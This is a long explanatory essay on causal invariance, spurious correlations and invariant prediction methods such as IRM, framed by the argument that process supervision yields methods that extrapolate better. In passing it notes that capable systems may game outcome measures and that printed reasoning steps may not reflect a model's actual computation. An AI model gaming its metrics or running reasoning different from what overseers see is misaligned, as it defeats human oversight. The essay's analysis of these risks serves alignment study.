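# Causal invariance and the claim that understood methods extrapolate

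## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Causal invariance is the idea that the relation between a cause and its effect stays the same when the conditions around it change. Researchers in statistics and machine learning use it to explain why some prediction rules still work on new data and others fail. It also lends support to the view that an AI system will cope better with unfamiliar conditions if its developer rewards methods that people understand and approve of, rather than whatever gets good results.

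Suppose two image classifiers distinguish huskies from wolves, one by features of the animal, such as the shape of its face, and the other by whether there is snow behind it. If every wolf in the test photographs stands in snow and no husky does, the two can score equally well. Only the first will correctly identify a husky photographed in snow. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a classifier of the second kind on 20 hand-picked photographs, with snow behind every wolf and behind none of the huskies. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's color or pose.

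### Rewarding steps and rewarding results

Outcome supervision gives a system training feedback only on its final result, while process supervision gives feedback on the steps it takes. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem that shows the difference. It asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day. A language model rewarded only for right answers worked out six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled the six and got 12, which is correct. Outcome supervision gives that solution full reward. Under process supervision, a human rater looks for the first step with a major mistake, and that step and all later ones count as wrong.

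The argument concerns methods more than feedback, so it needs two more terms. A human-endorsed method is a way of doing a task that people have examined, understand and approve of, however well it scores. An outcome-selected method survived because it scored well, whether or not anyone understands it. Process supervision is the obvious way to train for endorsed methods, and OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) lists reasoning "endorsed by humans" among the approach's benefits. But process supervision doesn't guarantee endorsed methods. Uesato and colleagues point out that a person who rates a step may judge the step itself or may defer to how such steps have turned out. A rater who defers to past results is still selecting for outcomes, one step at a time.

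### Conditions that change and relations that do not

An environment is a set of conditions under which people collect data, such as a particular hospital, country or year. A distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it is later used on. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays from three American hospitals. It had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so its position helped to predict how common the disease was at each hospital. Nobody would expect this relationship between position and disease to hold at a fourth hospital.

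The token is an example of a spurious correlation, an association that helps prediction in training but can change or vanish elsewhere. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Their example is a classifier for cows and camels. In one country 80% of the cow pictures might show green pasture, and in another 90%. That difference is evidence that pasture is not part of being a cow. If the two rates were equal, the data would not contain this evidence. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which tests an invariance method on text, treats it as a crucial assumption that the spurious correlations vary across the training environments while the useful relations stay the same.

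Other writers use "spurious" differently. Statisticians apply it to any correlation that is not causal, but when Bell and Wang surveyed 287 machine-learning papers, they found only 12 that relied on this definition. In 126 papers, a spurious correlation was one that fails to generalize, and in 53 it was one that a human would not use (a paper could fall into several groups). The choice of definition matters to the argument. If a spurious correlation is one that humans would not use, then human methods avoid spurious correlations by definition, but this doesn't show whether those methods will work on X-rays from a fourth hospital.

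A different problem with the statistical definition is that some non-causal correlations are stable. The phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, but a model that predicted tidal range from moonlight might do reasonably well.

A causal mechanism is the process that sets the value of one variable from the variables that directly cause it. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, define cause by intervention: X has a causal effect on Y if, for some pair of values, setting X to one gives a different distribution of Y than setting it to the other. They illustrate this with two genes whose activity shows the same strong correlation with a trait, so these measurements alone cannot distinguish them. Knocking out gene A, which directly causes the trait, weakens it, while knocking out gene B,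 which only shares a common cause with the trait, has no effect on it.

Altitude and temperature illustrate stability. In the version in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), altitude A causes temperature T. Two countries can have different mixes of high and low ground, so the distribution p(A) differs between them, while p(T | A), the distribution of temperatures at a given altitude, stays nearly the same. A rule that predicts altitude from temperature depends on how much high ground a country has, so it works poorly in a country with a different mix.

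### Trust without a track record

In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organization building an AI research assistant called Elicit, argued for supervising process. They said that people often trust a result because they understand the work that went into it. Their first example is the James Webb Space Telescope. Its engineers and astronomers were confident in it because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Archeologists also rely on understanding their method when they date the first stone tools from the sediment around them, since nobody can go back and observe when the tools were made.

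The telescope is a less pure case than it first appears, because engineers presumably understand the modules partly from testing them repeatedly. The plan therefore relies on a good deal of outcome data about the modules, but none about the telescope as a whole.

Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for preferring process, neither of which is causal invariance. For long-range tasks such as forecasting decades ahead, outcome data are expensive or impossible to get. Where outcome measures do exist, a capable system may learn to game them. A reader commenting under Ought's post raised distribution shift, arguing that a developer who optimizes for the outcome alone, with no insight into the process behind it, risks bad behavior on data unlike the training data. Stuhlmüller and Byun also concede that in computer vision and language processing, end-to-end training on results replaced more structured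 systems, which now do much worse on standard benchmarks. That matters less here than it might, because a benchmark that draws its test data from the same source as its training data provides little evidence of how a system will handle a shift.

The essay *Gears vs Behavior* connects understanding to distribution shift. Suppose a box has a crank on one side and a wheel on the other, and a team fits a statistical model to hundreds of thousands of measurements of both. The model predicts the wheel's motion very well as long as people turn the crank by hand. Then someone attaches a motor, and the crank spins faster than in any of the measurements. A person who has opened the box and seen the gears can still work out what the wheel will do. They can also work out what would happen if someone threw a never-used switch that disconnects the gears. The essay grants that with abundant data and no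 shift, a model that leaves out the gears can predict very well.

### Four premises

Together, these ideas form an argument with four premises. The argument is a reconstruction from the work of different people, who were mostly arguing for something else.

1. **Stability.** Methods that follow causal mechanisms keep working under distribution shift.
2. **Endorsement.** The methods people endorse tend to follow causal mechanisms.
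3. **Selection.** Methods selected only for success tend to exploit spurious correlations.
4. **Execution.** The method people approved is the one the system actually runs.

The conclusion is that systems trained toward human-endorsed methods will hold up better under distribution shift than systems trained for success alone.

The stability premise has the longest history. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who shaped much of the modern theory of causation, argued that a causal mechanism stays the same when outside influences disturb other mechanisms, and *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) builds on that idea. The premise does not cover disturbances to the mechanism itself. In their worked example, Arjovsky and colleagues let the environment change almost anything except the equation that produces the target, where only the amount of noise may vary, within limits. If a shift violates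 the premise, as throwing the switch on the gearbox does, a method can follow the true causes and still fail because those causes now work differently.

The endorsement premise rests on people having a good sense of which rules are plausible. They do seem to have one (few would accept "white at the bottom of the picture" as a definition of a wolf). If the premise is false, people will approve of methods that track spurious correlations, and those methods will fail like any others. *Gears vs Behavior* describes a case that is awkward for the premise, although the essay uses it for a different purpose. The Phillips curve, a negative relation between inflation and unemployment, held through almost a century of data. Experts examined it and built policy on it. By 1976 the economist Robert Lucas was complaining that an inference from the curve, that permanent inflation would produce a permanent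 boom, had become a "cornerstone of the theory of economic policy". The relation broke down when central banks pursued more inflation and people adjusted their expectations.

A defender can reply that those experts never understood the curve because they lacked an account of the individual decisions behind it, and that Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps, who had such accounts, predicted the breakdown. That seems right, but the reply takes "understand" to mean "know the true mechanism", which makes the endorsement premise trivially true and applicable to few of the methods that people actually approve. If "understand" instead means "find sensible after careful study", the premise applies to plenty of methods, but the Phillips curve is evidence against it.

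The selection premise is the reason to expect endorsed methods to extrapolate better than methods found by training for success. Arjovsky and colleagues state it strongly, describing machines that minimize training error as "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data". If the premise is false, and training for success finds the causes too, then endorsed methods may still extrapolate but have no advantage. How far the premise holds probably depends on the task. Uesato and colleagues expect rewarding correct answers to encourage sound reasoning more in mathematics than elsewhere, because wrong steps in a calculation rarely lead to the right number. There are more ways to succeed for bad reasons when the task is to please users.

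If the execution premise is false, people have approved a description while the system does something else, and the merits of the described method are irrelevant. People who work on process supervision have long had this worry. Uesato and colleagues caution that a model's written steps need not represent its internal reasoning, most of which happens inside the network. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* criticizes the idea more strongly, calling it an equivocation between a plan to audit the steps that an AI system prints out and a hope that nothing else important happens between printouts. The risk depends heavily on which version of process supervision a developer adopts. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, would count a system as process-supervised even if it spent five hours on reasoning that no human could see, provided that it had no contact with the outside world in that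 time and that people judged the step it then proposed. Only the version from Stuhlmüller and Byun, who want to limit how much unseen processing there is, tries to make the execution premise true.

### Three claims inside one conclusion

"Hold up better" can mean that endorsed methods are more accurate under shift, that they lose less accuracy under shift, or that their failures are easier to predict. Writers often treat these as the same claim, but evidence for one doesn't necessarily support another.

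A second experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues provides figures for the two claims about accuracy. They trained a classifier to sort posts from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It relied on words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. They then removed by hand many of the features that would not generalize and trained another version. On held-out posts from the same groups, the original scored 94.0% and the cleaned version 88.6%. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, 819 for each, the original scored 57.3%, not far above chance, and the cleaned version 69.0%. The cleaned classifier was therefore 11.7 points more accurate after the shift, and its accuracy fell by 19.6 points, compared with 36.7 for the original.

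One of the two claims can be true when the other is false. A rule that drops from 75% to 73% loses very little, but it is still a worse choice than one that drops from 95% to 80%. The newsgroup case also favors endorsed methods, because the researchers chose a dataset they knew to be flawed, and because people vetted only the features and left ordinary training to set the weights of those that remained.

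Foreseeing failure is a different matter again, because seeing what a method relies on can be enough. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten predictions of their snow classifier, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten of the students trusted it to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. When the students then saw the same pictures with the regions behind each prediction highlighted, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow, though the classifier had not changed and nobody had endorsed its method.

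The foreseeability claim therefore depends less on the four premises. It needs execution, since people cannot anticipate the failures of a method that the system is not running. It does not need stability, because someone who has looked inside the gearbox knows that the wheel will stop when the switch is flipped. The telescope example mainly supports this claim. Engineers who understand every module can list the ways a deployment might go wrong, which is a good reason to want that understanding, but it does not show that their telescope will outperform one designed by an automated trial-and-error search.

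## Why causal predictors hold up when conditions change

In the 1940s, economists ran into the problem behind the stability premise. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Trygve Haavelmo (1944) described how researchers would fit a simple relation to economic data, find that it fitted better than theory gave them reason to expect, and then see it fail on new data. He compared this to testing a car on a flat, dry road and recording its top speed at each position of the gas pedal. The record may be very accurate, and good enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it can stop being true as soon as any working part of the car changes. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little autonomy, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a lot of autonomy because they describe how some parts of the car work whatever happens in the others.

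Haavelmo considered all the structures an economy might plausibly have, and called a relation more autonomous if it would hold in more of them. He distinguished autonomy from persistence, which is how long a relation actually lasts and depends on which changes happen to occur. The Phillips curve's long persistence was only weak evidence of autonomy, since central banks had not yet tried to exploit it. Haavelmo had no systematic method for finding autonomous relations, and called the task "a matter of intuition and factual knowledge; it is an art".

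Woodward's *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) turned the idea into a philosophical account of causal explanation. A falling barometer reading precedes a storm but, for Woodward, does not explain it, because changing the reading by hand would not bring on a storm. He defines an intervention on X as a change that comes from outside, affects Y only through X (if at all), and is not correlated with Y's other causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls such a change "surgical" and uses a drug trial to show why the restrictions matter. If being given a drug helps patients recover only through the placebo effect, taking the drug is correlated with recovery even though the drug itself does nothing.

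On this account, a relation is invariant if it continues to hold under some class of interventions, though not necessarily all. An equation that gives a plant's height from its water and fertilizer may hold under modest changes in both, but it will fail if the plant is heated to 1,000°C. Woodward points out that Coulomb's law of electric force also fails at very small distances, so the two equations differ only in degree. The claim that causal methods keep working under distribution shift is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which shifts.

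### Structural equations and interventions

A structural equation states how the world sets the value of a variable. In the barometer case there are three:

- Pressure ← noise
- Reading ← pressure + noise
- Storm ← pressure + noise

The arrow replaces the equals sign because the equation runs in one direction, from causes to effect. "Noise" stands for all the other influences on the effect, and each equation here has its own independent noise. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the rest unchanged. If someone sets the dial by hand, the second equation becomes "Reading ← the value that person chose". The storm's equation stays the same, but the reading no longer helps to predict storms.

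A causal predictor uses only the direct causes of its target. Suppose that Y ← f(direct causes, noise), and that environments may differ in any way that doesn't change this equation or the distribution of its noise. Then the distribution of Y given its direct causes is the same in every environment, because f and the noise distribution determine it. The proof is trivial, as Bühlmann (2018) notes in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*. The substantive part is the assumption that environments don't change Y's equation. The result doesn't rule out other stable predictors, some of which may be more accurate.

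### A worked example

The cost and the benefit of a causal predictor both show up in a three-variable example from Arjovsky and colleagues:

- X1 ← noise with variance 10
- Y ← X1 + U, where U is noise with variance 10
- X2 ← Y + V, where V is noise with variance 1

The noise terms have mean zero and are independent of each other. X1 causes Y. X2 is an anti-causal feature, meaning it is an effect of the target, as a symptom is an effect of a disease. X2 predicts Y much better than X1 does, because it differs from Y only by V, while X1 differs from Y by U.

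Take a rule that predicts Y as aX1 + bX2. Substituting the equations gives what it gets wrong:

Y − aX1 − bX2 = (1 − a − b)X1 + (1 − b)U − bV

Since the three terms are independent, the mean squared error (just "error" from here on) is the sum of their variances:

10(1 − a − b)² + 10(1 − b)² + b²

Least squares, the standard way to fit such a rule, picks the a and b that minimize this error. The first term is zero when a = 1 − b, and the sum of the other two is smallest at b = 10/11. The weights are therefore 1/11 on X1 and 10/11 on X2, and the error is 10/121 + 100/121, or about 0.91. The causal predictor, Y = X1, has a = 1 and b = 0, and its error is 10. As long as nothing changes, using the effect as well as the cause makes the error eleven times smaller.

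Now suppose that X2 comes loose from Y. Its new equation is pure noise, with the same variance as before, which was 10 + 10 + 1 = 21. The least-squares rule still puts a weight of 10/11 on it, so its mistake is (10/11)X1 + U − (10/11)X2, and its error is

(100/121) × 10 + 10 + (100/121) × 21 = 35.6

The causal predictor's error is still 10. Always guessing zero would give an error of 20, the variance of Y, so the fitted rule is now worse than using neither feature. Looking at each feature separately would not reveal the change, because X1 and X2 have the same means and variances as before and differ only in no longer being correlated with each other.

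In a milder change, X2 still tracks Y, but less precisely. If V has variance v instead of 1, the least-squares rule's mistake is U/11 − (10/11)V and its error is (10 + 100v)/121. This error matches the causal predictor's error of 10 only when v reaches 12. Even then X2 is still worth using, but the old weight of 10/11 is too large. A rule refitted to the noisier data would give X2 a weight of 10/22 and have an error of about 5.5, well below that of the causal predictor.

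A constant offset does damage sooner. If an instrument reads too high by c, the least-squares rule's error grows by (100/121)c², and the causal predictor has the lower error once c exceeds about 3.3. That is less than the standard deviation of X2, 4.6.

| What changes | Error using X1 and X2 | Error using X1 only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.91 | 10 |
| The variance of X1, by any amount | 0.91 | 10 |
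| Noise in X2 rises from 1 to 5 | 4.2 | 10 |
| Noise in X2 rises from 1 to 12 | 10 | 10 |
| X2 becomes independent noise with variance 21 | 35.6 | 10 |
| X2 gets stuck at one million | about 830 billion | 10 |
| Noise in Y rises from 10 to 20 | 0.99 | 20 |

When the noise in X2 rises to 5, the causal predictor loses no accuracy and the two-feature least-squares rule loses a good deal, but the two-feature rule still has less than half the causal predictor's error. In the last row, the noise in Y doubles and so does the causal predictor's error, which remains the larger of the two. The two-feature rule's error hardly increases, because X2 reflects the actual value of Y, noise included. The causal predictor's weight is still right, because the best weight on X1 alone is 1 in every environment in the table. The best weight on X2 in the two-feature rule depends on the noise in both Y and X2, and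 is 20/21 when the noise in Y is 20. Haavelmo called a relation built out of several others "confluent" and noted that it is never more autonomous than the relations it combines.

### The worst-case theorem

The row with the stuck instrument contains the idea of the general result. Suppose that a developer does not know which environment comes next and wants the predictor f whose greatest error is as small as possible:

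choose f to minimize the maximum, over environments e, of E_e[(Y − f(X))²]

Here X stands for all the features and E_e is the average in environment e. If the environments include every intervention on the features, however strong, the solution is the causal predictor. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits Nicolai Meinshausen with showing that this solution is unique in the linear case.

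The reasoning for the linear case is short. Let β be the causal coefficients, with zeros for features that are not causes, and let b be any other set of coefficients. If someone sets the features independently of the noise U in Y, the error of b is

Var(U) + E[((β − b)·X)²]

No predictor can avoid the first term. The second is zero when b equals β, and otherwise it grows without limit as the features move in a direction where β and b disagree. So every predictor except the causal one has an infinite worst-case error. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) point out in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* that the causal predictor's error is Var(U) in every environment, provided that the noise is additive and independent of the causes. Otherwise, the right prediction for each value of the causes stays the same, but the average error can change with how often each value occurs.

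Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out what the theorem assumes before they test it:

- The features include all the direct causes of Y.
- The mechanism that produces Y is the same in every environment.
- The features may undergo arbitrarily large interventions.

The third condition does not essentially depend on large interventions. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) prove in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that the causal function is a worst-case solution if even one possible intervention removes every trace of Y's noise from the features. In the worked example, this happens in the environment where X2 is no longer linked to Y. Nothing there predicts U, so no rule can have an error below 10, and the causal predictor has an error of exactly 10 there and in every other environment that leaves Y's equation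 unchanged. The causal predictor can lose its guarantee only if interventions can weaken the link between X2 and Y but cannot remove it entirely.

Kühne and colleagues construct an example of such a link. Y is a fair coin flip with no causes among the features, so the causal predictor always predicts 50%. One feature, X1, always matches Y when a second feature, X2, is off, and is wrong with probability p < 1/2 when X2 is on. Even if an adversary has full control of X2, a predictor that uses both features does better than the causal predictor in every environment, because the adversary can't make X1 wrong with probability greater than p. With p at 10%, the mean squared error is at most 0.09, against 0.25 for always predicting 50%.

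The theorem is about the true causal function, but a developer has only an estimate of it. Large interventions take the features outside the range of the training data, where two functions that agree on every training example may disagree completely. A linear model continues in a straight line there, but a flexible model such as a neural network could predict almost anything. Christiansen and colleagues show that generalizing to interventions beyond the training range requires strong assumptions about the shape of the function. Knowing the right causes is not enough to determine that shape. In the gearbox example, besides knowing that the crank drives the wheel, one has to know the gear ratio and that it is the same at high speed.

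### What a hidden confounder does

A hidden confounder is an unmeasured variable that influences both the features and the target. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, give an example small enough to work through:

- Y ← C1 + C2 + noise
- X ← C1 − C2 + noise

C1, C2 and both noise terms are independent and have variance 1. Nobody has measured C1, a cause of Y. X carries information about C1, so it can serve as a proxy even though it does not cause Y.

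Suppose that C1 averages zero in training. The best rule that uses only the observed cause is Y = C2. It omits C1 and the noise, so its error is 2. Least squares on both features gives Y = (3C2 + X)/2, with an error of 1.5. Now let the average of C1 move to m, perhaps because the data come from another country. The error of the causal-only rule becomes 2 + m², and that of the least-squares rule becomes 1.5 + m²/4. When m = 2, the errors are 6 and 2.5. The causal-only rule was already less accurate in training, and its error also increases four times as much after the shift.

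Y's equation has not changed, but the relation between Y and its observed causes has, because the average of Y at a given C2 is now C2 + m. Including the proxy X reduces the resulting error, since X rises along with C1. It makes predictions worse only if something disturbs X itself. Extra noise in X with variance d raises the error of the rule with the proxy to 1.5 + d/4, which exceeds the causal-only rule's error when d is greater than 2. Zuo and Wang also fitted both rules to simulated data from 20 training environments for each type of shift. The rule with the proxy did better under shifts in C1 and C2, and did worse only when X was heavily disturbed.

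Confounding can also bias the coefficient of a true cause. Suppose H is a hidden variable with variance 1, X ← H + noise with variance 1, and Y ← X + H. (X might be exercise, Y health and H wealth.) Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit, so the causal coefficient is 1. But people with a high X tend to have a high H, so least squares on X gives a coefficient of 1.5. As long as the relationship between X and H holds, the least-squares rule has a mean squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for the causal coefficient. If a program then assigns X at random with the same variance, the error of the least-squares rule rises to 1.5, while that of the causal coefficient stays at 1.

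So it is not enough for people to approve the right features and leave training to set the weights, as Ribeiro and colleagues did to clean up their newsgroup classifier, because the weights will reflect any confounding in the data. The causal coefficient is not always the best choice either. Christiansen and colleagues show that if every possible shift leaves the confounding in place, the causal function generally does not minimize the worst-case error. But any function with a smaller worst-case error makes predictions whose mean squared distance from the causal ones is at most four times the variance of the part of Y that the features do not cause.

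### Mild shifts and severe ones

Most developers expect some shift, but not an arbitrarily large one. Suppose that in the worked example the noise in X2 may rise, but never above some limit v, and that nothing else changes. The rule with the smallest worst-case error is then the least-squares rule for noise of exactly v. It puts a weight of 10/(10 + v) on X2 and the rest on X1, and its worst-case error is 10v/(10 + v). With a limit of 12, the weight on X2 is 0.45 and the worst-case error is 5.5. With a limit of 90, they are 0.1 and 9. The rule becomes the causal predictor only in the limit as v goes to infinity. *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (2020) makes the general point that least squares and the causal coefficients are the two ends of a spectrum of predictors, each optimal for its own class of shifts.

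Anchor regression, which Bühlmann and coauthors developed, lets a developer choose a point on that spectrum. It needs an "anchor", a variable such as country or year that no other variable in the system influences. The method splits a rule's mistakes into the part that the anchor predicts and the part that it doesn't, and minimizes

(mean square of the unpredicted part) + γ × (mean square of the predicted part)

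With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalizes mistakes that vary systematically between countries or years. Bühlmann reports that, for linear models, the quantity above exactly equals the worst-case error over all shifts of the kind that the anchor already causes, with up to γ times the variance found in the training data. A developer who wants protection against shifts twice as large as the typical difference between past years would set γ to 4. Unlike the theorem about causal predictors, this result holds even with hidden confounders or when the anchor acts directly on Y. The guarantee covers only the directions in which the anchor has moved the data, so it does not cover kinds of change that did not occur in any past year.

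Any intermediate choice requires a developer to guess how large the shifts will be. Christiansen and colleagues prove that a rule designed for one class of shifts has a worst-case error no greater than the causal predictor's as long as the real shifts belong to that class, but that it can do worse if they don't. The rule designed for noise of up to 12 in X2 illustrates both results. Its error is 3.2 when nothing changes, and it remains lower than the causal predictor's until the noise reaches 34, almost three times the limit the rule was designed for. At a noise level of 100, its error is 23.6. The margin between 12 and 34 seems generous, and I would expect developers to choose this rule in many applications.

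A developer sometimes knows more about which features will shift than about how much they will shift. Kühne and colleagues describe an insurer that predicts claims from a car's safety features, which affect the risk of an accident, and from its color, which is only correlated with that risk. A customer who can get quotes online may choose another color to lower the premium, which leaves the risk unchanged. If the customer adds safety features instead, the prediction and the risk both fall. Using the predictor causes the shift in this example, so a non-causal feature that people can easily change is unlikely to stay reliable, however well it predicted claims in the past.

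Some effects of the target are beyond the reach of any intervention, though, and leaving them out discards useful information. Kühne and colleagues prove that a predictor based on the direct causes, these effects, and the effects' other causes is at least as accurate as the causal predictor in every environment. In their linear simulation, both predictors had a constant error whatever the adversary did, and the one that included the untouched effect had the lower error. A predictor that used every feature did well against weak interventions, but its error climbed steeply as they grew stronger. Nastl and Hardt likewise found in simulations that causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme shift by reversing the sign of the relation between the target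 and the non-causal features. The causal predictor won under that shift but lost when the relation was left unchanged.

The theorem therefore supports the stability premise in one respect: a causal predictor limits the error that large shifts in the features can cause, though it is less accurate when shifts are small or absent. In the worked example, the causal predictor has an error of 10, while the predictor that also uses X2 has an error of 0.91 when nothing shifts. If the only danger is that X2 turns into noise, the causal predictor has the lower average error only when that happens in more than 26% of environments. If the danger is an instrument stuck at one million, the causal predictor has the lower average error even when that happens in only one environment in 90 billion. A developer cannot use causal theory to determine which of these situations is closer to their own, and whether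 real datasets meet the theorem's conditions has to be tested by experiment.

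## Learning invariant predictors from several environments

The worst-case theorem helps only if someone knows which features are the causes. Often nobody does, and in image recognition the raw features are pixels, none of which causes anything of interest. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have therefore tried to find the stable relations by comparing data from several environments.

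Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), makes that comparison impossible because it minimizes the average error on the pooled training data. Pooling equal numbers of cow pictures from the countries with 80% and 90% pasture gives 85% pasture, the same as pooling two countries with 85% each. Arjovsky and colleagues give a real example, the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the people who compiled MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. The shuffling also destroyed the evidence about which features of a digit stay the same from one writer to the next.

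Keeping the environments apart is not enough by itself to avoid spurious correlations. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, minimizing the error in the worst training environment amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the environments' errors, so the resulting rule still absorbs these correlations. A better clue is whether a rule's best weights stay the same across environments. In the regression example, this was true only of the rule that used the cause alone. An invariant predictor uses only features whose relation to the target is the same in every environment considered.

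### Testing every subset of features

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned this clue into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction. The faster of their two versions for linear models works as follows:

1. Pick a subset of the features, starting with the empty one.
2. Fit the target to that subset by least squares, using all the data, and record what the fit gets wrong for each example.
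3. Test whether these mistakes have the same mean and variance in every environment. Reject the subset if they differ significantly, for instance at the 5% level.
4. Repeat this for every other subset.
5. Output only the features that appear in every accepted subset.

The method guarantees, with a probability of at least 95%, that every feature in the output is a true cause. This assumes that the target's equation and noise are the same in all environments, that the data include all the direct causes, and that there is no hidden confounder. Under these assumptions, the set of true causes passes the test at least 95% of the time. Whenever it passes, the output contains only true causes, because the output is the overlap of all the accepted sets. The method doesn't require knowing what changed between the environments or which variables the change affected.

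Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data from gene-knockout experiments. One gene's activity varied more in the knockout experiments than in the undisturbed data, so the empty subset failed. After they accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant. The output therefore had to be either that gene or nothing, depending on whether some subset without it also passed.

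The procedure often returns no predictors. The table shows its results for the regression example, where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, assuming unlimited data and two environments that differ in only one way.

| Subset tested | Variance of X1 rises from 10 to 30 | Noise in X2 rises from 1 to 5 | Noise in Y rises from 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| X1 | accepted | accepted | rejected |
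| X2 | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| X1 and X2 | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Output | X1 | nothing | nothing |

When only the noise in X2 changes, Y has the same distribution in both environments, so the empty subset passes the test and the overlap of all passing subsets is empty. When the noise in Y changes, even the true cause fails, because the procedure requires prediction errors to have the same spread in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues object to this requirement because noise levels often vary in practice and the best prediction rule doesn't depend on them.

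For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that the procedure can identify all the causes if each feature is disturbed separately in some environment. In some causal structures, disturbing a single, correctly chosen cause is enough. A researcher with only one dataset can split it into environments, by year for example, as long as the splitting variable is not an effect of the target.

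The method also takes a lot of computation when there are many features to consider. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and forty have about a trillion. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the number of causes in advance or discarding unpromising features first. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a general shortcut is unlikely to exist. It proves that even an easier problem is NP-hard: deciding whether any set of features has the same nonzero least-squares weights in two environments, given exact knowledge of how all the variables are correlated in each. A fast algorithm for this problem would also quickly solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Finding the most predictive linear rule for the same data takes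 only routine arithmetic.

Gu and colleagues also offer a way to avoid the worst case. Their estimator adds a penalty on each feature's weight to pooled least squares, with larger penalties for features that make predictions vary more between environments. As the overall penalty increases, the fitted rule moves gradually from the most predictive one to the causal one. Limiting the computation keeps the method fast, but it then finds the causes only under extra assumptions about how the variables are related.

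### Learning the features as well

All of this requires a list of meaningful features. For photographs, a network has to compute features such as the shape of an animal from the pixels. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, learns the features and the predictor together. Let Φ be the function that turns an input into features, w a classifier that uses those features, and R_e(w∘Φ) the average error of the combination in environment e. The objective has two levels:

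choose Φ and w to minimize the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over the training environments,

subject to the condition that, in each training environment, no other classifier w′ makes R_e(w′∘Φ) lower.

The condition is the inner level. If Φ encodes both the animal's shape and the background, the best classifier for the country with 90% pasture relies on the background more than the best classifier for the country with 80%. No single w is best in both, so this Φ is not allowed. If Φ encodes only the shape, the same w can be best in both countries. The outer level selects the allowed combination of Φ and w with the lowest error. Without the outer level, a Φ that gave the same output for every picture could qualify, since no classifier could use that output to tell the animals apart.

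Solving this exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every environment each time Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore developed a practical version, IRMv1, in which Φ outputs the prediction itself and w is a single number fixed at 1:

minimize the sum over e of R_e(Φ) + λ × (the derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²

The derivative measures how quickly the error in environment e would change if someone scaled all the predictions up slightly. If it is zero, and the error measure is a standard one such as squared error, no rescaling would improve the predictions there. λ sets the weight of this penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary ERM. For squared error, the derivative is twice the average of Φ × (Φ − Y), so the penalty is zero when the product of prediction and mistake averages to zero. Fixing w at 1 does not restrict the possible predictions, because doubling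 w and halving Φ leaves every prediction unchanged.

### Colored MNIST

To test IRMv1, Arjovsky and colleagues built a task in which they knew the right answer. They labeled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. Next they colored each image red or green. The color matched the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

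Because of the flipped labels, a classifier that recognizes every digit correctly is only 75% accurate, while a rule based only on color averages 85% in training. A model trained to minimize training error will therefore rely on color, which gives the right answer for only 10% of the test images.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
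| ERM on images with the color removed | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

IRM's accuracy was 16.6 points lower than ERM's in training but almost 50 points higher on the test, where it still fell 8 points short of the best invariant rule. The comparison also favored IRM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the original experimenters chose its settings partly by looking at performance in the test environment, which a developer facing an unknown shift cannot do. When Kamath and colleagues ran both methods with random settings and squared error, IRMv1 still did much better than ERM on the test. But they could not identify the good IRMv1 networks from the training data. The network that scored best on IRMv1's own training objective did notably worse on the test than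 a constant prediction of zero, halfway between the two classes.

### How many environments it takes

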